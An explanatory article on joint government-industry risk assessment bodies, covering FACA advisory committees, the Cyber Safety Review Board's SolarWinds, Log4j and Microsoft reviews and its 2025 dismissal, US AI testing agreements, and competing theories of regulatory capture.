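# Joint government and industry risk assessment bodies and who sets their agenda

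## What joint risk assessment bodies are and how they work

A joint risk assessment body is a standing or temporary arrangement in which government and industry both help to identify, measure or rank the risks of a technology. Some are committees of a dozen or so outsiders who advise an agency. Others are research institutes, groups of companies that share warnings, or agreements under which a company gives an unreleased product to government testers. Governments have used them for vaccines, vehicle exhaust and computer networks, and since 2023 for artificial intelligence (AI). A body's agenda consists of the risks it examines and the order and terms in which it examines them. The people who appoint its members, fund it and hold the data can all shape that agenda.

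Governments bring companies into this work mainly because a manufacturer holds the test results, accident reports and design files, and employs many of the people who can interpret them. AI is an extreme case because only the developer has the model before release. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon also learn little from a version that refuses to discuss weapons, and only the developer can supply one without the refusals. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations,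 some on unreleased models.

Speed is another reason to use voluntary agreements. To force a company to disclose something, an agency usually needs a statute, then has to write a rule and defend it in court, whereas a voluntary agreement only needs both sides to sign. Some officials also think compulsion is worse policy. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, warned in October 2026 against overregulating AI and urged closer work with industry to counter China and secure critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

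The drawback of joint bodies is that the companies being assessed help carry out the assessment. A company knows which data would embarrass it, can suggest which hazards to study first, and can leave if its participation is voluntary. Officials who depend on a company's goodwill for future evidence have some reason to go easy on it. Governments keep accepting this arrangement because an assessment made without the company's data might be worse.

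### Five forms

An advisory committee is a group of outsiders that gives a government agency collective advice, which the agency need not follow. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) lists the seats that the law sets for one example, the US Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines. The health secretary appoints nine members: three health professionals, three members of the general public and three lawyers. At least two of the public members must be legal representatives of children whom a vaccine injured or killed. One lawyer must have experience representing such claimants, and another must have experience representing vaccine manufacturers, which is the only one of the nine seats that guarantees industry a voice. Four senior federal health officials also attend but cannot vote.

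An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member organisation through which companies in one sector exchange threat reports with each other and with government. American financial firms have run one, the Financial Services ISAC, since 1999. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first to cover a technology instead of an infrastructure sector, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave no timeline but said officials wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed "a separate, parallel group". In July 2026 the White House announced a group with a similar purpose, in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching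 AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

A jointly funded research institute pools public and corporate money for scientific studies, as the Health Effects Institute in Boston has done for air pollution since 1980. An incident review board investigates how a failure happened, roughly as air-crash investigators do. In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together federal officials and private security experts to study major hacks.

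Under an AI testing agreement, a developer lets government staff examine its models. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the developer releases it. The American testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

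| Form and example | Who convenes it | Who sits on it | Who pays | Who supplies the data | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee: Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines | Congress, by statute; the health secretary appoints | Nine outsiders, plus four officials without a vote | The health department | Agency staff, members, outside witnesses | Advice that the secretary may reject |
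| Information-sharing centre: Financial Services ISAC | Companies, with government encouragement | Member firms | Members, through dues | Members and government agencies | Alerts and threat reports, mostly for members |
| Jointly funded research institute: Health Effects Institute | The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers | Scientists, mostly from universities | The agency and the manufacturers | Researchers with grants from the institute | Published studies and reviews |
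| Incident review board: Cyber Safety Review Board | Department of Homeland Security | Officials and private security experts | The department | Companies caught up in the incident, voluntarily | Public reports with recommendations |
| AI testing agreement: CAISSI | Commerce Department and the developer | No panel; government evaluators work with the developer's staff | Government, for its own testers | The developer, which provides the model | Test results for officials and the developer |

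The US government pays for CAISSI's testers, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. But the testers can evaluate an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and a taskforce of national security specialists from across government gives regular feedback. CAISSI also writes voluntary guidance, including a draft on "uplift", the extent to which AI help raises a person's ability to carry out a task. NIST has opened the draft for comment until 22 February 2027.

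### Regulators, self-regulation and lobbying

Regulators can compel companies to meet standards. ABC News contrasts AI with car safety, where staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration run cars into walls with dummies inside, analyse and publish the results, and prescribe national standards. CAISSI has no comparable power over AI developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its task is to "establish voluntary agreements" with them and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Regulators often take advice from committees that have no such power. A panel of outside experts may recommend that the Food and Drug Administration approve a drug, but the agency makes the decision.

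In industry self-regulation, companies write the rules and check on each other with no public partner. This can be hard to distinguish from a joint body. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and two months later, ABC News reported, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A president's request alone does not create a joint body, because officials must also help identify, measure or rank the risks. On the public evidence, this pact looks closer to self-regulation.

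Lobbyists can meet officials and send them papers, but they do not sit on the joint committee, so they cannot vote on its findings or amend its drafts. A company can have a lobbyist meeting the minister and a toxicologist on the committee at the same time.

### The rules for American advisory committees

Most American advisory committees operate under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). Congress passed it amid complaints that committees had multiplied and that they worked inconsistently and without transparency. A Senate report of that year warned that, without public scrutiny, "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision-makers. The act generally covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 such committees in the 2023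 fiscal year. Congress had required 58 per cent by statute, and presidents had ordered 3 per cent.

Under the act, in U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), a committee may not meet until the responsible officials have filed its charter. The charter sets out the committee's objectives and scope, its duties, the office it reports to, its likely cost and the expected number of meetings. Officials must file it again every two years.

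Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the committee's work. The act contains no formula for a fair balance, and courts have left agencies broad discretion over it, according to *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Those who create a committee must also include provisions to ensure that its advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest", so the rule covers influence from the government as well as from outside interests. But the rule is general, and the people who draft a committee's founding documents decide what counts as inappropriate.

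Anyone with an interest may attend meetings or submit a statement. Officials must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally at least 15 days ahead. An agency head can close a session on grounds that open-government law allows, but must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The public can also inspect minutes, drafts, working papers and agendas, except material exempt under freedom-of-information law.

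The advice is not binding, but within a year of a presidential committee's public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what the administration proposes to do, or why it will do nothing. This could soon matter for AI, because Trump has commissioned a report on its risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he established by executive order, according to The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

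The rule that every committee must have a designated federal officer may affect which risks a committee studies more than the rules on openness do. The officer is a government employee who must call or approve each meeting, and no meeting can take place without the officer. The officer may also adjourn a meeting whenever he or she judges that to be in the public interest, and approves the agenda on all but presidential committees. The agency usually provides the staff and the room. An advisory committee may therefore be free to reach its own conclusions but still depend on its host agency for the list of subjects. Some joint bodies are exempt from these rules altogether. For example, the Secretary of Homeland Security exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council from FACA, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council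 Charter* (2023).

### Representatives and experts

Outsiders on a FACA committee usually serve either as representatives or as "special government employees". A representative speaks for an organisation or a recognisable group, such as an industry, a trade union or an environmental movement, and is expected to be partial. A special government employee is an expert who serves for no more than 130 days in a year and must give the government his or her own best judgment. Congress created the second category in 1962 because the ordinary rules on conflicts of interest made outside experts hard to hire. A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that could reasonably be expected to sway a member's judgment.

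An agency's classification of a committee member determines whether it reviews the member's financial interests. Special government employees must file financial disclosure statements, and a criminal statute bars them from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. Agencies do not review representatives this way, which is logical because a representative's interest is already known. For example, a toxicologist employed by a pesticide maker could serve as the industry's representative and argue its case at every meeting, and readers of the minutes could discount what she says. If she served as a special government employee instead, she would have to disclose her financial interests, and she might well need to obtain a waiver or withdraw when the committee reached her employer's product.

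The arrangement fails when an agency wants impartial expertise but appoints the expert as a representative. GAO examined nine departments and agencies in 2003 and 2004 and found that three of them, Agriculture, Energy and the Interior, appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, including people they asked for advice on the government's behalf. Some of these members "represented" only their own field of expertise. The three departments therefore could not know what conflicts of interest their advisers had. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that such appointments were wrong but rejected GAO's criticism of its guidance. GAO did not try to establish whether any of the members had a conflict, so its finding, now more than twenty years old, shows that checks were missing but is little evidence of biased advice.

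Whether a registered lobbyist may serve on an advisory committee can depend on how the lobbyist's role is labelled. In June 2010 President Obama directed agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees at all. The White House budget office later revised its guidance on the policy. *Notice of Intent To Establish a Federal Advisory Committee* (2024), a call for members from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees FACA, gives the narrower rule that a lobbyist may not serve as an individual expert but may sit on the same committee as the representative of a particular group, organisation or association.

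## What it means to set a risk body's agenda

Setting the agenda of a joint risk assessment body means making five decisions, and one person rarely makes them all. The decisions are which risks to include, how to word the question about them, what evidence to admit, how to score and rank the risks, and what to publish.

The convening authority usually sets a body's scope. This is the official or agency that creates the body, appoints its members, sets its task and can dissolve it. A legislature can also fix the scope by statute. Companies have some control too, such as when AI developers choose which unreleased models to submit for testing.

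Whoever drafts the task also words the question, though a chair or the staff may narrow it later. If a panel asks whether a pesticide is safe at the doses farm workers receive, it will look for signs of poisoning at those doses. If it asks whether farmers could manage with something less toxic, it also has to study the alternatives, and it may judge the pesticide less favorably on the same toxicology. Testers who want to know how much an AI model helps a novice build a weapon face a similar choice. They will probably measure a larger effect if they compare the novice with someone who has no help than with someone who has a search engine.

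The chair and staff normally decide what counts as evidence, such as whether to rely on a manufacturer's unpublished studies. Anyone who holds data also has a say, because a body without legal powers cannot force them to share it. Staff often choose the scale and the method for combining scores before members score the risks. Publication can require the consent of several parties. The members have to agree on a text, the convening authority receives it, and lawyers or companies may ask for cuts.

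### An invented ranking

In this invented example, a body's ten members score risks A, B and C from 1 to 10, and the body ranks the risks by mean score. Each industry member scores A at 9, B at 4 and C at 5. Each outside member scores A at 6, B at 8 and C at 6.

| Industry members out of ten | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C | Top risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | A |
| Three | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.7 | A |
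| Two | 6.6 | 7.2 | 5.8 | B |

With seven industry members, the mean for A is (7 × 9 + 3 × 6) ÷ 10, or 8.1, and B comes last. With two, B comes first. The convening authority has changed only who sits on the body, and no member has changed their mind. Changing a single seat can be enough, since going from two industry members to three puts A narrowly ahead.

The ranking also depends on which average the staff use. With three industry members, A's mean score is a tenth of a point higher than B's. If the staff used the median instead, B would win 8 to 6, because seven of the ten members gave it an 8.

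Now suppose that no one will supply data on B, and the staff drop it because they cannot assess it. A then beats C by 8.1 to 5.3 with seven industry members and by 6.6 to 5.8 with two. Reformers could cut industry's seats from seven to two and A would still be the top risk. The final scores would show that a panel with eight outsiders chose A, but not that B had been dropped.

The example assumes that industry members all score risks the same way and differently from everyone else, which may not be true of real members. The last step does not depend on that assumption, because a body cannot rank a risk it never scores.

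### Matters that never reach a decision

Political scientists have argued about cases like the missing B since the 1960s. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider claimed that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. He called organisation "the mobilization of bias" and wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". This can happen without bad faith. A committee of toxicologists that meets four times a year to review new products can handle a dispute about doses well but has no obvious place for the complaint that there are too many new products.

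In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes both winning contested decisions and keeping matters from being contested, so that only issues harmless to the powerful come up. They were replying to scholars, above all Robert Dahl, who measured power by looking at who won contested decisions. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits there in silence, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to be in a minority of one. A researcher who read the minutes would find no dispute and might conclude that everyone was content.

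Nelson Polsby, Raymond Wolfinger and other critics objected that such a "non-decision" is hard to observe. Countless things fail to happen in any town or committee, and a researcher who picks one and blames the powerful may only be revealing what they wanted people to discuss.

In 1962, Bachrach and Baratz proposed studying an institution's rules and customs, working out who gains and who loses from them, and then looking at how those who gain keep matters off the agenda. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), they argued that a non-decision is a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, so it can leave traces such as a complaint or a shelved proposal. Researchers who find no grievance, open or hidden, should in their view presume that people agree. This makes the idea testable but, as Steven Lukes later objected, it overlooks people who have been harmed without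 knowing it.

Applying the test to a risk body means looking for a risk that it did not examine even though somebody with standing asked it to. Such requests are usually informal and hard to trace. The US Cyber Safety Review Board is a useful case because the president made the request in writing.

### SolarWinds and the board's first assignment

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the board. He required its first review to "relate to" the events that had led officials to set up an emergency coordination group in December 2020, namely the SolarWinds attack. Russian state hackers had broken into SolarWinds, a company whose software was used across the government and by thousands of businesses. They used malicious code and a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from targets including the Treasury and the agency that looks after American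 nuclear weapons.

The board started work nine months later. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) let the director of CISA, which is part of the department, appoint members. The secretary also exempted the board from FACA because members would handle sensitive material. PBS reported that officials announced at the launch that the first review would instead cover Log4j, free software that programmers build into other programs to log activity. In December 2021 the public had learned of a flaw in Log4j that let attackers take over machines.

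Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA director Jen Easterly, not the board's members, assigned the Log4j review, with the White House's agreement. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), only the president, the secretary and the CISA director can assign a review, unless an incident is grave enough to trigger one automatically.

Over the next two years, officials gave several reasons for not reviewing SolarWinds. In July 2022 the board's chair, Robert Silvers, a senior department official, told reporters that Log4j had been the best use of the board's expertise at the time. Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the deputy chair, said that the two incidents had many parallels, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Safety Review Board Closes the Book on SolarWinds* (2022). When ProPublica investigated in 2024, Silvers said that others had already "closely studied"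 SolarWinds. The department had also told auditors that the 90-day deadline in Biden's order was "unachievable" and that a review at that point would duplicate earlier work.

Urgency is a plausible reason for choosing Log4j first. Log4j sat in millions of systems, and one federal department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the flaw. Bennie Thompson, the Democratic chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, welcomed the choice. But urgency in early 2022 cannot explain why the board also passed over SolarWinds for its second review, of an extortion gang called Lapsus$, and its third, of a later hack at Microsoft. The deadline is a weaker reason, because it applied to any first review. The board needed nearly 136 days for Log4j.

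GAO published a study of the SolarWinds attack in 2022 without approaching Microsoft, and the National Security Council's review is secret. ProPublica had reported that a whistleblower inside Microsoft warned the company about the flaw, and that the company declined to fix it. Microsoft responded in an earlier ProPublica article that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched "the industry consensus". No government body has publicly examined that dispute.

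In a draft audit of the 2021 order, GAO found that the board had not carried out the SolarWinds review and recommended that it do so. The department objected. In April 2024 GAO marked the requirement as fully implemented, based on the board's Log4j report and the separate, secret federal review. GAO had not read the secret review, although it had interviewed people who worked on it. Outside its footnotes, the Log4j report mentions SolarWinds at most once. Biden's phrase "relate to" was loose enough to allow such a reading, though several outside experts told ProPublica they found it baffling.

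CISA's published criteria for choosing incidents are about as loose. Officials consider how severe an incident was, what new lessons it might yield and whether others have already analysed it, along with "any other factor" in the public interest. CISA doesn't weight these factors, so officials can cite the severity of SolarWinds to justify reviewing it or the existing studies to justify not reviewing it.

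Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, suspects that the government was protecting itself, because a proper review would have had to document "serious negligence" by federal agencies. Others might suspect Microsoft, which had an employee on the first board and a lot to lose. ProPublica reported no direct evidence for either theory. The case therefore meets only part of Bachrach and Baratz's test, because identifiable officials set aside a written demand, but nobody has shown that they did it to protect an interest.

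Officials may have preferred Log4j to SolarWinds because they expected to get more evidence about it, without intending any favour to Microsoft. In a review of its own first proceedings, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) called Log4j an "easy" case for getting companies to cooperate, since it was a flaw in free software that affected thousands of organisations, few of them under investigation. Even then, some refused to hand over what the board asked for. The board had no power to subpoena documents, and it warned that a company at the centre of an attack might have reason to keep quiet. If this concern did influence officials, SolarWinds resembles risk B in the invented example.

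### The company seats and the Microsoft report

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) lists fifteen members who worked on the review, seven of them from outside government. Those seven included employees of Google, Verizon, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft, though the Microsoft lawyer, Kemba Walden, moved to a White House post a month before publication. The topic was comfortable for industry because it concerned software that no company sold, and the board stressed that it was "not focused on assigning blame".

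Private members served as special government employees, which required them to disclose their finances. CISA also required them to recuse themselves from any review of products made by their employer or its competitors, and from matters in which they had a financial stake. Ethics lawyers on the department's permanent staff approved each recusal decision.

The rules mattered in August 2023, when the board received its third assignment. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had got into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. This time Mayorkas named a company's product in the assignment, asking the board to assess "the recent Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion" and to look more broadly at how cloud companies check users' identities.

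CISA counted four recusals, while ProPublica counted six: three private members, including Adkins of Google, and three officials whose agencies sent replacements. Either way, twelve members took part. Only four came from outside government, and none of them worked for a big cloud company.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". The hackers had used a digital signing key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021, and the company still did not know how they had stolen it. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, using activity logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The board recommended that cloud companies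 provide such logs for free, and suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting new features on hold until security improved.

Microsoft was not obliged to cooperate, but the board said it did so fully. The board's persistence also got results. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of the key, and in November it admitted to the board that the explanation was wrong. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would.

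So a joint body with technology executives among its members could publish findings that Microsoft must have hated. Officials had clearly put the company in scope, and the executives with the clearest conflicts of interest had stepped aside. Microsoft promised to carry out all the recommendations, but its president, Brad Smith, told Congress it was "a mistake" to put a company's competitors on the board and warned that other companies might cooperate less.

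Smith's complaint is stronger about the evidence than about the panel, since Adkins had withdrawn. The 20 organisations that the board consulted included Amazon, Google, IBM and Oracle, which all compete with Microsoft in cloud computing, and a recusal rule for members does not cover witnesses. The board criticised Microsoft partly because other providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Outsiders cannot easily check who said what, because many footnotes in the board's report contain only the word "Anonymized". Still, the evidence for Microsoft's use of an old key and its late correction does not depend on a rival's testimony.

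Wyden's worry about officials judging their own agencies is harder to settle. Only five of the 25 recommendations come under the heading for the US government, which might suggest that officials went easy on their agencies. But the hackers got in through Microsoft's failures, and that alone might explain the small number.

### The dismissal in 2025

The board's next subject was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies, but the board never reported on it. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's.

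Huffman's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to making national security the priority, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. A spokesperson said the department would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" against its security mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that the new leadership should be free to decide the future of a board whose members the Biden administration had appointed. Thompson accused Trump of trying to fill the board with loyalists.

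Huffman dismissed every committee at once, so the memo is poor evidence that anyone wanted to stop the Salt Typhoon inquiry in particular. But the inquiry still stopped, and the convening authority had therefore removed a risk from the agenda without having to give a view on it.

Some Republicans also objected to the board's design. In 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino argued that companies might "curry favor" with the CISA director to win a seat on the board and investigate their competitors, MeriTalk reported. He complained that neither Congress nor the public could see how the agency chose members or decided on recusals, which he thought could discourage companies from sharing information.

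Four Democratic senators, including Wyden, asked the department in May 2025 to bring the board back. Their letter, in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), listed the SolarWinds hack among the incidents on which the board had led "crucial fact-finding", although Wyden had complained for years that the board had not investigated that hack.

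The department had not revived the board by late November 2026. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that Microsoft's email service, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all suffered serious failures within six days that month, and that the organizations were largely left to investigate their own failures. Officials did not attribute any of the failures to hackers. The old board might not have reviewed them, because none of its three completed reviews concerned an accident. Rosenzweig (2026) wrote in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that CISA, whose director used to appoint the board's members, had been without a leader since January 2025.

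Two bills would create a successor to the board and add AI to its remit. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent board with subpoena power that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers the second bill, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced in November. Torres had asked GAO in 2022 to examine how the old board handled its first assignment. The board in their bill would sit inside CISA, as the old one did. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

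## What counts as capture and what counts as independence

Capture is the lasting diversion of a public body, by those it assesses, from the public interest towards their own. Anyone who suspects that Microsoft kept SolarWinds off the Cyber Safety Review Board's list of reviews is alleging capture. One missing review would be thin evidence of a lasting diversion, especially since the board later published a damning report on Microsoft. Scholars disagree about how much an accuser has to prove. Most of them wrote about regulators, which can ban products or license companies, so their theories need some adjusting for bodies that only study and rank risks.

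### Four theories of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in a 1971 article. He argued that industries want things that only the state can provide, such as rules that keep out competitors, and that politicians supply them in return for votes and money. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but later writers on capture usually start from his account.

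Stigler thought researchers should infer a policy's real purpose from who gains and who loses by it. This method requires very little evidence because, as the economist Roger Noll observed, every policy leaves somebody better off. The cyber board's choice of Log4j would count as evidence of capture simply because a review of free software suited the companies that sell software. Even an admiring essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

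Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter test. Regulation is captured only if it moves repeatedly or consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A researcher therefore has to say what the public interest is, in terms that others could show to be wrong, and document a shift away from it. The researcher must also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift and that this pressure explains a good part of it.

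Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

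Few accusations of capture would meet this test. Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could enter the market, probably comes closest of any American agency to meeting it. Even there, they say, proof of the airlines' role is hard to find.

The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it be inferred from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. A researcher could likewise infer it from an advisory committee's charter, although the official who drafted the charter may have left out the risk in dispute.

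Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken regulation instead of obtaining regulation that benefits them. This is probably the greater danger for a joint risk assessment body, which cannot grant licences but can leave a hazard unstudied.

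Intent matters much less in the theory of information capture. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes how an agency can lose control of a decision because it receives too much information. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how long or technical those comments may be. A company with money can send large amounts of detail, follow up with meetings and petitions, and threaten to sue. Poorer groups cannot afford to keep reading and drop out, so the agency's staff hear from only one side. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the company is not trying to manipulate anyone. A case that fits her theory can therefore fail Carpenter and Moss's test. To establish information capture, a researcher would need to know who submitted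 what, when the opponents gave up, and which parts of the final rule followed comments that nobody had answered.

Wagner says less about the opposite problem, in which companies keep information secret or make it expensive to obtain. This may well be the bigger problem for joint risk bodies, because a committee can skim a long submission but cannot read test results that a company refuses to share. Some companies refused the cyber board's requests during the Log4j review.

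Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators can come to share an industry's outlook even when nobody has bribed or swamped them, because people trust members of their own group, defer to those of higher status and listen to those they know socially. He draws partly on experiments. In one, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, though they had assigned the label more or less at random, and the other players offered the stars more money. Kwak also recounts a 2010 meeting at a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the new consumer protection agency's team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

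Experiments with trivia quizzes cannot show that status swayed a particular official. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove cultural capture decided the outcome, because a person's beliefs always have several possible explanations. A toxicologist who has spent twenty years at conferences with industry colleagues may rank a hazard low because of their influence or because she has read the studies. Kwak also accepts that his idea of capture is looser than Carpenter and Moss's, which requires that companies deliberately set out to shape officials' thinking for their own benefit and that the public was harmed as a result.

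### Seats, friendly findings and revolving doors

An industry seat gives a company a chance to influence a body's work, but it does not show that the company did so or that the other members went along. The cyber board included technology executives when it blamed Microsoft for the 2023 intrusion, although the most conflicted of them had stepped aside.

A finding that pleases the industry is weak evidence of capture, because the finding may be correct. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, says the failures before BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill point to a clear case of capture, because the agency did not protect the public and the companies it regulated had considerable influence over it. He distinguishes this from cases in which an agency adopts a policy that companies happen to favour.

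The movement of people between government and industry jobs, known as the revolving door, can raise suspicion of capture but does not prove it. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to please future employers. But companies also hire former officials for their knowledge of the subject, and some of those officials would have made the same decisions without any prospect of a job. Carpenter and Moss compare motive to a son's quarrel with his father shortly before the father's murder, which gives the police a reason to investigate the son but no grounds for convicting him. Better evidence of capture would be a change in an official's decisions once a job offer was likely, compared with the decisions of colleagues who stayed in government.

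### What resembles capture

Experts may agree with an industry because the evidence supports it. If scientists with no ties to the industry reach the same conclusion from the same data, capture is a less likely explanation. But a panel of sincere experts can still be biased. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who said companies can back people who already share their views, without having to change anyone's mind. Other interviewees mentioned invitations to advisory boards and endowed professorships. A convening authority that picks from the best-known names could then end up with a panel that leans one way.

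Dependence on scarce expertise is also easy to mistake for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to those who have it, which for AI often means dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. Dependence makes capture easier, but officials can rely on a company's engineers and still ask questions the company dislikes. The US government's AI testing centre depends on developers for access to unreleased models. That dependence would become capture if developers repeatedly used their control over access to steer the testers away from certain risks.

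Political direction means that the government of the day controls a body's questions or findings. A government elected on a promise of light regulation might order a body to stop studying a risk, and companies might welcome the order. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation through elected institutions is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation that a regulator starts by itself, because voters have had a say.

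Capture and independence can be hard to tell apart in practice, since companies lobby governments as well as committees. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 promised faster permits for data centres, partly through cuts to environmental rules. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, this went further than the public comments had suggested. The administration may have had its own reasons, or companies may have asked for more in private than in public. The campaign group Issue One counted $36 million in lobbying by eight of the largest technology companies in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The figure indicates how much effort the companies made, but it doesn't establish whether the money changed the plan.

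### What experts said about AI companies

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The researchers contacted nobody who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI models. They showed the interviewees a table of ways industries influence policy, asked which mattered most in American AI policy, and invited them to add others. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

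| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Stressing competition with China; hosting workshops on which harms matter; promoting companies' own voluntary standards |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories; researchers' need for companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising favourable uses of AI |
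| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials' deference to well-known executives and to "builders" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Interviewees gave several examples of agenda-setting that would apply to a risk body. A British policy expert said that companies give officials their own account of the main harms. An AI ethics researcher complained that developers treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the chief measure of ethics, which draws attention away from jobs, economic inequality and democratic control of AI. The researcher added that the heavy focus on generating text and images means that police, military and surveillance uses are overlooked. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else.

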